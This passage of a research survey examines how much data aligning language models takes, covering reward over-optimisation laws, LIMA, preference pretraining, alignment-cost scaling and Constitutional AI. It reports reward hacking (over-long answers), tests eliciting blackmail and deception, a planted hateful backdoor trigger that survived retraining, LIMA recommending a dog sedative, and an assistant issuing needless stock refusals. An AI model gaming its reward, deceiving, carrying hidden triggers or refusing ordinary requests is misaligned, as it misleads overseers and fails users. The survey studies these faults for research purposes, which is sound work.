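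Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with human judges would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard instead. They had it score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. This let them compare the score the policy was optimised for with its gold score.

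They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In both cases, they measured how far the policy had moved from the starting model by KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become, averaged over the new policy's responses and expressed in nats. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10 nats for 60,000.

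Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed two formulas:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means over-optimisation sets in sooner. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The team chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

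Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise. Some of the optimisation then selects responses that score well only because of the noise, and if the noise varies as much as the true reward, only half of the apparent gain is real. This slows improvement but doesn't reverse it. They attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to score them higher, and the policy then learns to write answers far longer than anyone wants.

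β declined roughly with the logarithm of reward model size. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean pattern as the dataset grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

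Adding an explicit penalty on divergence did not help in this set-up. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

Collecting comparisons in rounds could do more. Suppose the developer retrains the reward model k times on fresh comparisons, as Meta did with its weekly batches for Llama 2. If α and β stay the same and each round covers an equal distance, the formula for reinforcement learning gains the term β · d · log k. Going from one round to four would then add as much as going from four to sixteen. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail once the rounds become very short.

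Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

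### A limit set by data and divergence

Gao and colleagues left the effect of dataset size without a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. The gain in average true reward over the starting model is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence budget (the limit on how far training may move the policy), and σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible responses. The fraction of those responses relevant to any given prompt is p. Every comparison carries over to every prompt when p is 1, but when p is 0.01, only one compared response in a hundred is relevant to the next prompt.

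The limit comes from a simplified model in which each response has an independent reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward response among the 2pM relevant ones. The best of N normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and setting N = 2pM gives the part of the limit that depends on data.

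The divergence budget limits the gain in a similar way. Picking the best of N responses, where the starting model would pick one at random, uses at most log N nats. A budget of K nats therefore allows picking the best of about e^K responses, which gains at most σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies.

The table gives the data limit for several dataset sizes, including the earlier estimates of 80,000 and 7.6 million for the developer with twenty principles.

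| Comparisons (M) | Data limit if p = 1 | Data limit if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | 2.3σ |
| 4,800 | 4.3σ | 3.0σ |
| 80,000 | 4.9σ | 3.8σ |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 4.2σ |
| 7.6 million | 5.8σ | 4.9σ |

If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises the limit by 37 per cent. Increasing it from 80,000 to 7.6 million would cost the developer 95 times as much and raise the limit by less than one σ if p is 1, or by about one σ if p is 0.01.

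The divergence budget may rule out even these increases. Picking the best of 8,192 responses uses about 8 nats, which caps the gain at 4σ. The data limit reaches 4σ at about 1,500 comparisons if p = 1, or about 150,000 if p = 0.01. Past that point, more comparisons cannot raise the overall limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of what the data could support unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

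These figures are ceilings, and a real reward model may gain much less from its data. Aouad and colleagues also proved that if raters compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, the gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) for large datasets and budgets. This is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

It is much less informative about how many comparisons a developer needs. Because the number of comparisons, M, appears inside a logarithm, doubling the logarithm means squaring M. With p = 1 and a budget of 8 nats, the ceiling stops depending on data at 1,500 comparisons, but the proven construction keeps improving until about 4.5 million. A developer who collects only 1,500 labels may therefore have far too few.

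### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. They drew 1,000 prompts from Arena 140K, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 600 responses to each, and paired the responses to make 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

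The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every reward model, the team found the value of N at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest true reward. They also tried exponential tilting, which raises the probability of each response according to its score to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning under a divergence penalty. Some runs used noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6 per cent of them.

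For each set of runs, they asked which function of M best described the growth in true reward. The table gives the share of the variation that each function explained, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
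| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The poor fits for M and √M are strong evidence that returns diminish steeply. The case for √log M over log M is weaker. With the smallest reward model, the two fitted about equally well, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger models, √log M fitted better when the labels were exact, by a small but statistically significant margin. The paper's headline fit of 97 to 99 per cent applies only to exact labels. With noisy labels, the fit was between 94.7 and 96.3 per cent, and the team did not run the largest reward model on them.

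Which of the two functions is right makes only a modest difference to a developer's plans. If √log M is right and the divergence budget allows it, going from 300,000 comparisons to 7.6 million would add about 42 per cent as much true reward as going from 600 to 300,000 did. Under log M, the figure would be 52 per cent.

The experiment tested the shape of the curve but not its height, because each fit had two adjustable constants. It did not estimate p, which Aouad and colleagues treat as a stylised quantity, but the results are still relevant to it. Best-of-8,192 caps the divergence at about 8 nats, so with p = 1 and a perfectly efficient reward model, the gain should have levelled off at around 1,500 comparisons, but it kept rising up to 300,000. Either comparisons carried over between prompts very poorly, with p below about 0.005, or the reward models extracted much less from their data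 than the ceiling allows. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the ceiling and the proven construction are so far apart when measured in comparisons.

The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset had two prompts and the largest had 1,000. Some of the improvement must have come from the greater variety of prompts, and the experiment provides no way to separate this from the effect of more comparisons. A developer therefore can't use it to choose between 300 comparisons on each of 1,000 prompts and one comparison on each of 300,000.

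### Where the law may not hold

Replacing people with a 70-billion-parameter model makes the experiment affordable, but it also gives the labels a single, consistent standard. In the noisy runs, errors were independent across labels, so they tended to average out, unlike the errors that human raters share. Gao and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in their own set-up, which has no gap between what people choose and what they want. They also warned that reward models may be too similar to each other for results obtained using only reward models to apply to people.

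Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that the original model had already written, and did not train the policy. Reinforcement learning can make a model produce responses that it would almost never have given before, and a reward model is least reliable on those responses. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning also needed far more nats of divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain. A developer therefore cannot copy a budget of 8 nats from one method to the other.

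The theory also assumes that the developer fixes the list of pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their rewards. Developers who collect comparisons in rounds break this assumption and may benefit from doing so. The theory also treats rewards as normally distributed, but in four prompts the team examined, the true rewards were skewed towards low values, which generally leaves less room for improvement at the top.

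For a developer with a chosen set of values, the law's most serious limitation is that it describes an average over prompts. Suppose that referring people to medical experts matters in one prompt out of 200, and that the model gets every one of these wrong, losing 4σ each time. The average falls by only 0.02σ. With p = 1, doubling the dataset from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the data limit by 0.13σ, over six times as much. A developer watching the average would see the model improve while it failed completely on one of the twenty principles. If no prompt in the dataset touches a principle, the law does not predict how the model will treat it, and Zhu and colleagues' example suggests that the model could treat it as a vice.

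### Choosing which comparisons to buy

If returns diminish within each kind of case, it makes sense to spread comparisons over more cases. The earlier figure of 7.6 million assumed 4,000 comparisons for each of 1,900 combinations of principles and uses. In a rough model where comparisons carry over perfectly within a case and not at all between cases, the data limit is 4.2σ in each case with 4,000 comparisons and 3.9σ with 1,000. Collecting only 1,000 per case would lower the limit by 8 per cent and save 5.7 million comparisons, or about $32 million at the Llama 2 price.

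Cutting to a thousand comparisons might go too far, since the reward models of 2022 needed roughly 2,000 before they began to learn anything useful. However, those models were learning to judge responses in general, and a developer who adds a case to an existing reward model starts with one that can already do that. Anthropic's early results with 500 comparisons, after training on public votes, also suggest that the threshold depends on the starting point.

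A developer can also choose individual pairs to fill gaps in coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest finding two responses whose features differ in a direction that earlier comparisons barely covered, and asking people to compare them next. In their privacy example, 999 comparisons concern tone and one concerns privacy, and the model learns the wrong preference about privacy 27 per cent of the time. Moving 20 comparisons from tone to privacy would reduce that to about 1 per cent.

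*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that chooses all the pairs before anyone labels them. It repeatedly picks the two policies whose expected behaviour differs most in directions that the existing pairs don't cover, then records an example of each. Human experts then judge the whole collection, which they can do in parallel. The number of labels needed grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. Because the choice of pairs doesn't depend on any particular reward, a developer who revises its specification could have people relabel the same pairs under the new one.

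That guarantee, like the main results of Zhu and colleagues, is for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It shows that choosing pairs for coverage is enough to find a good policy, but it can't be used to calculate what percentage fewer comparisons a language model would need. The privacy example needs far fewer comparisons because someone already knows that privacy is a feature. In practice, a developer would have to rely on the features of a pretrained model, which may not separate the developer's principles so neatly.

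The measured savings come from filtering comparisons after people have labelled them. Zhang and colleagues use a method that keeps 50 to 64 per cent of the pairs. They defined a pair's influence as how much a training step on it would reduce the loss on a separate validation set. They divided 5,000 pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training on each group separately. The low-influence pairs made the model worse at predicting held-out preferences. The high-influence pairs helped at first but then led to overfitting. The middle group gave the steadiest improvement.

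Calculating influence exactly for those 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours on a model with about a billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues replaced the calculation with two faster scores. One compares the model's loss on a pair with that of a second model trained on the validation set. The other measures how much more likely the model is to produce the chosen response than the rejected one, relative to its starting point. Combining the two scores took about five minutes, and the selected pairs overlapped by 70 to 78 per cent with those from the exact calculation.

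Both scores depend on the label, so this method reduces the amount of training but not the amount of labelling. A developer would still pay to label every pair, including the 36 to 50 per cent that the filter discards, but would get a better model from the same labels.

When the aim is to teach particular values, the filter could discard a pair about a rare conflict between principles along with the careless labels, because that pair may have little influence on a validation set of ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on general measures of response quality, which would barely change if such pairs were lost. To keep them, a developer would need a validation set that covers every principle it cares about, and would have to pay people to label that set too.

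## What pretraining and model size already supply

The data counts so far start at post-training, after the base model has been trained on trillions of tokens. Much of that text is about how people should treat one another. If the model learned about values from it, the developer's examples only have to indicate which values to act on, which could take far less data than teaching those values from scratch.

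### Knowing a value and acting on it

As late as 2019, leading researchers disagreed about whether anyone could get an AI system to understand human values. AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was hard to see how self-play would teach a system what a promise is. Language models eased this doubt because they learn from what people write. In *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a Transformer article about why some researchers have become less worried, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that a model pretrained on human text "understands human values fairly innately". He quit his job in AI safety because he expects current methods to be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also written that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining.

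A written specification, such as a constitution with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, works only if the model already has a good idea of what those words mean, because no document could define them for every case.

The vast range of motivations a model learns from pretraining includes bad ones. Fiction and news contain both blackmailers and their victims, and a base model can continue the text of either. Understanding why blackmail is wrong also helps in writing a convincing threat. According to Transformer, tests designed to provoke bad behaviour have produced blackmail, deception and cheating in models that could presumably explain what was wrong with all three. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman.

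Larger models can also become more accurate without behaving better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters before any corrective training. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of false answers fell from 53 per cent in the smallest model to 12 per cent in the largest. But when the prompt described a person and their views, the share of answers matching those views rose from 61 to 96 per cent. On questions about seeking power, gaining wealth and resisting correction, 37 to 48 per cent of answers were risky, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

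Agreement rose mostly on political questions, so the rise doesn't show that the largest model could have given a correct answer but didn't. A base model may be accurately predicting what the person in the prompt would say. That fits the advocates' claim that the ability is already there, but it also means that more pretraining will not make the model take on the role the developer wants.

### A thousand demonstrations

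The best-known attempt to make that choice with very little data is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 demonstrations, or about 750,000 tokens, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 400 of the demonstrations from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They chose varied prompts but kept the responses in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

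To evaluate LIMA, the researchers collected one response from each model to 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and picked the better one or called it a tie. LIMA won or tied in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. It also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers then examined 50 of LIMA's responses more closely and judged half of them excellent and six failures.

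From these results, Zhou and colleagues argued for the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align it. In a further test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade its responses. More varied prompts and better example responses improved the grades, but using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in later conversations from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

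These are impressive results for so little data, but they mostly concern helpfulness. Only 13 of the 1,000 demonstrations showed the model refusing all or part of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. With so few prompts, the overall rate could plausibly be from 63 to 90 per cent. When one user asked how to break up a colleague's relationship, LIMA called this unethical. But when another wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA suggested a sedating drug and described the tablets. The model evidently had some concept of not harming others, but 13 examples were not enough to make it apply that concept reliably, especially when the bad intent was only implied.

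Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak response. They also said that writing training examples like LIMA's takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

### Tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Later in 2023, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing the models' word choices. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the same text up to that point and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model chose. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", along with words that begin refusals and safety warnings.

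If tuning changes so little, a good prompt might achieve the same result. Lin and colleagues gave base models a written instruction and three worked examples, without further training. On their own test of 1,000 instructions, the prompted models matched or beat two tuned models, Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat.

The token count is weaker evidence about values than about knowledge, because in the test the base model predicts each token from the text the tuned model has already written. Once a reply begins "I'm sorry, but I", almost any language model will complete the refusal. In a 200-token reply, one changed token at the start may decide whether the user gets help with a crime, but it adds only half a percentage point to the share of tokens that changed.

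Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned several base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In mathematics and multi-step reasoning, formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

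Accuracy (P) followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by 1.15. The law cannot hold indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. The pattern was also less regular for instruction following, the most subjective of the four tasks and probably the closest to following a specification.

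The same team compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. They measured accuracy and used GPT-4o to choose the better response.

| Test | Accuracy with LIMA's examples | Accuracy with task examples | GPT-4o preferred LIMA version | GPT-4o preferred task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
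| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong 85 per cent of the time. This casts some doubt on the original evidence for LIMA, which came mainly from preferences, though its human judges may have been harder to impress. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly concludes from the research that followed LIMA that much of the difference between base and tuned models is stylistic, but that reasoning may not be so superficial.

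Following a set of values takes both style and reasoning. Declining politely is a matter of style, which a hundred examples may well be enough to teach. Judging whether a request about chemicals is dangerous, or whether privacy should give way to accuracy in a medical summary, is more like answering a multi-step question. None of these experiments tested that kind of judgement directly, but the results for reasoning suggest that it would keep improving with more data.

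### Measuring adaptation in bits

Part of the disagreement arose because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to make it perform a task well:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use the model θ

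The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of changes to the model's parameters. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, so the team searched for short programs that worked, and their lengths are upper limits on it.

Before tuning, the base models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. Reaching the best score on an instruction-following test took just over 10 million bits, about 1.25 megabytes. The smallest model in the study, SmolLM3, needed about 6 gigabytes before its mathematics score levelled off. These results also answer Raghavendra and colleagues, because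 a model can reach a good score with little added information and still need much more to reach the best possible one.

For models with ordinary post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the scores. This may be partly because their post-training data included examples of both tasks.

By this measure, the choices in a value specification take very few bits to write down. A fixed order for twenty principles takes 62 bits, which follows from the earlier count of yes-or-no answers. A separate yes-or-no answer for each of the 1,900 combinations of principles and uses takes 1,900 bits, or about 240 bytes, less than half the length of the mathematics program. If a base model already recognised every principle and every conflict, the developer would have very little left to specify.

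However, the measure counts only the program itself, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues often used a full training set to find a short one. They also wrote of "adapting" models instead of aligning them, to avoid confusion with AI safety. Their tasks had scores that a computer could calculate. A developer who wants a model to treat privacy properly has no such score to guide the search, and uses most of the labels to make one.

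### Public ratings as a head start

Extra pretraining can also reduce the number of labels a reward model needs. Askell and colleagues trained theirs on millions of pairs of texts drawn from public votes and Wikipedia edits. This step, called preference-model pretraining, comes after ordinary pretraining and before training on purpose-made comparisons.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" tested whether training a model on online votes, such as Reddit's, before fine-tuning it on purpose-made comparison pairs improves its accuracy. The tests covered human judgements of summaries, choosing sensible story continuations, and five sets of moral questions. With 500 pairs, average accuracy improved only in models with more than about a billion parameters. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. A large base model apparently has the concepts needed to learn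 from Reddit votes, and those votes help most when the developer has few labels of its own.

The format of the public data also mattered. Askell and colleagues turned each pair of texts, where A had more votes than B, into two comparisons. They trained the model to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and B higher with "bad" than with "good". With 500 purpose-made pairs, this was about 5 points more accurate on average than training the model to score A above B, and with 5,000 it was about 2 points more accurate. They explain that a full ranking gives the model strong preferences that it may have to unlearn, while the simpler labels teach it to recognise relevant features. A small experiment on artificial data supported this explanation. The result is encouraging for a developer whose values differ from those of Reddit's users.

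The team reported gains in accuracy, but not how many human comparisons the head start saved. If it meant that 500 comparisons per principle were enough, a developer with twenty principles would need 10,000 comparisons instead of 80,000. At the Llama 2 price, they would cost about $56,000 instead of $450,000. The experiment doesn't establish that 500 is enough, and its moral questions were much simpler than conflicts between principles in a real conversation.

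### What larger models gain from the same data

Askell and colleagues also tested how much a model gains from a fixed amount of guidance. They wrote a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet among models given the prompt, larger ones did better on a test of harmlessness. Larger models produced more toxic text without the prompt, but the prompt also reduced their toxicity more than it did for smaller models when the input was offensive.

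Guidance can also make a model less capable, an effect researchers call an alignment tax. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code, presumably because it confused them, but it improved the performance of the two largest models, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. It also made models of every size slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage. These 2021 results concern a prompt, and training might have had different effects.

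In Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, as Canale summarises it, RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters on general tests and raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion models. Any loss in performance also depends on the training method. RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tasks, but OpenAI greatly reduced the loss by mixing in ordinary pretraining text during RLHF.

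In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported a related threshold for moral self-correction, a model's ability to avoid harmful or biased output when instructed to. According to Canale's review, the ability appeared at 22 billion parameters. Writing an instruction takes less effort than almost any other form of guidance, so a developer with a model above such a threshold could replace some examples with a sentence.

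The parameter counts in these findings are specific to the models of their time. In Canale's own experiments, the model that lost capability during correction had only half a billion parameters. His method and tests were different, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable, but a 7-billion-parameter model released today won't necessarily lose capability as its predecessors did in 2022.

### How few parameters have to change

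Developers can alter a large model's behaviour by training relatively few parameters. In low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, they freeze the original parameters and train a small addition to some of the layers. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has about 16.8 million parameters. The addition reduces the input to, say, 16 numbers and expands it again, which takes only 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000 parameters, 0.8 per cent of the layer's total. Doubling the layer's width quadruples its parameters but only doubles the addition's, so the share falls as models grow. Canale's additions came to just under 2 per cent of a model with half a billion parameters and 0.3 per cent of one with 72 billion.

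Canale also reviews work in which removing about 3 per cent of a model's parameters, chosen because they were critical to safety, compromised its safety without making it much less useful. He takes this as evidence that a few parameters can strongly affect a model's behaviour, but warns against concluding that a behaviour occupies a fixed number of them. Attackers can exploit this too, since a handful of harmful examples can undo safety training.

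Changing few parameters does not necessarily mean needing few examples. Even 0.3 per cent of 72 billion parameters is over 200 million. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared the lengths of programs that stored low-rank additions, prompts or compressed examples, and those that stored low-rank additions were always the longest. LoRA reduces the memory and computing needed for fine-tuning, but the developer still has to supply examples that show what to change.

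### Whether alignment gets cheaper with size

Large models seem to learn more from each example, but they also cost more to train on each one, and some bad behaviours grow with size. Canale combines these effects in a simple formula. For each kind of risk, the burden of keeping a model within a fixed safety limit is

B(N) = aN^α

where N is usually the number of parameters, a sets the overall level and α determines how quickly the burden grows. The burden can be the number of failures a developer has to correct, the training data or computing needed, or the capability lost along the way. If α is 0.6, a model ten times as large has 4 times the burden. If α is 1.2, the burden is 16 times as large.

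Canale compares this with a budget that grows in proportion to N. Alignment then takes a shrinking share of the budget if α is below 1 and a growing share if α is above 1, which he calls alignment debt. This threshold depends on how fast the budget grows. Developers who increase pretraining data in step with parameters use compute in proportion to N², so for them the share would grow only if α exceeded 2.

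Canale's first measurement is a reanalysis of public data on Pythia classifiers, small language models trained for tasks such as detecting spam. The original researchers had attacked these models with text designed to fool them, then trained them on the successful attacks. Canale calculated how much computing this training needed to cut the attacks' success rate on the spam task to 10 per cent. The amount grew with model size N as N^0.60, with a 95 per cent interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of pretraining computing, it fell from about 0.3 to 0.03 per cent across eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

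The number of training examples needed fell with model size as N^−0.42, so a model ten times as large needed about 38 per cent as many. But the smallest models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, which could have made small models appear to need more examples than they did. Among the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimated exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. When the models were trained against a weaker attack instead, no model of any size met the target. The exponent therefore depends on the training method as much as on the risk.

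This is one author's analysis of small classifiers and one kind of risk, and it has little direct bearing on assistants. Canale's second study, on the Qwen2.5 models, is more relevant. He trained low-rank additions until each bad behaviour fell below a target, and required general knowledge to stay within 2 points of its starting level. The exponent for examples is the exponent for compute minus one, because the compute per example is proportional to N.

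| Behaviour to correct | Target rate | Exponent, computing | Exponent, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | at most 10% | −0.05 | −1.05 |
| Risky answers about power, wealth and correction | at most 5% | 0.48 | −0.52 |
| Agreeing with the person described | at most 55% | 0.83 | −0.17 |

The last column matters most to a developer who pays by the example, and none of the three estimates shows the number of examples rising with size. The figure for agreement is too uncertain to classify, since its interval for computing runs from 0.52 to 1.15. Still, the behaviour that worsened most with size did not clearly become harder to correct. Canale corrected it by training each model to give the same answer when the person was described as it had given without the description. The model's own answers served as the labels, so pretraining had supplied the desired behaviour as well as the undesired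 one.

Training against one fault also sometimes reduced another. Training against false answers reduced risky answers by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky answers reduced false ones by 14. Training against agreement barely affected either. A developer with twenty principles may therefore need less data than the principles would need separately, but can't count on that for every principle.

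There are good reasons not to extend these lines to the largest models. A large model gives few false answers to begin with, so it has less to correct. When Canale set the target at half of each model's starting rate instead of a fixed 10 per cent, the computing exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 to 0.57 on a comparable measure. The exponents for false and risky answers also rose towards 1 among the larger models. All his tests offered two possible answers, and a model might learn to handle that format without behaving any better in conversation.

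Canale shows why we should expect such a rise if a burden combines several kinds of failure. Suppose one kind adds 10 × N^0.4 to the burden and another adds N^1.3, where N is the number of parameters in billions. From 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, the total grows with an exponent of 0.61. From 100 billion to a trillion, the exponent is 1.24, because the faster-growing failure now makes up most of the total. A developer who had studied only the smaller models would have planned for the slower-growing failure instead.

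The measurements also leave out the work of finding out what needs correcting. In a final test, Canale planted a hidden behaviour in five models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, making them produce a hateful phrase whenever a certain trigger appeared. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When the trigger was missing, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

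## Replacing human labels with written principles and model judgements

Base models recognise many values before post-training begins, so a developer can ask a model to apply written principles instead of paying people to label every case. A model's judgements or rewritten responses, usually guided by the principles, are called AI feedback. AI feedback makes it affordable to cover far more cases, but the quality of the labels is limited by how well the model interprets the principles.

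### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work builds on. Anthropic's previous assistant had learned about harm from crowd workers' feedback, which tended to reward evasive answers. After one objectionable question, it could keep giving stock refusals for the rest of the conversation. Fixing this with human feedback would have meant collecting new labels under new instructions. The team instead wrote a list of short principles about harm, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them.

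The process begins with a model trained only to be helpful, which will assist with almost anything. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The developer then asks the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and the model replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the idea. The model goes through this cycle four times for each prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The developer then fine-tunes a base model on the original prompts paired with the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful responses.

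The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites still improved on the originals, and skipping the critique made little difference in large models. Using more principles didn't noticeably raise the harmlessness scores. This suggests that the 16 principles used in 2022, many of them very similar, worked more as a general reminder to avoid harm than as separate instructions. The experiment didn't test whether a model can tell distinct principles apart, which a developer with twenty of them would need it to do.

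In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two responses to each prompt. A feedback model receives both, along with one principle from a second set of 16, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the probability that the feedback model assigns to response A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of q trains the reward model to score A above B by log(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.39 when q is 0.8 and 4.60 when q is 0.99. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and then uses reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

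Bai and colleagues also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This made its judgements more accurate but pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the assistant trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. They got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which caps the gap between two scores at 0.41.

When principles conflict and are drawn at random, the number on each side determines how often the labels favour that side, regardless of the principles' importance. Suppose that three principles favour response A, one favours B, and the feedback model always follows the principle it is given. Three-quarters of the labels that draw on these four principles will favour A, even if the one favouring B is the most important. Developers who want to set the priorities themselves have to write a ranking into the instructions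 or give some principles more weight.

### The human labels that remain

The paper's claim to use no human labels for harmful outputs is accurate, but people still supplied a large share of the data.

| Input to Constitutional AI | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | none |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | none | 182,831 |
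| Principles | two sets of 16 | none |

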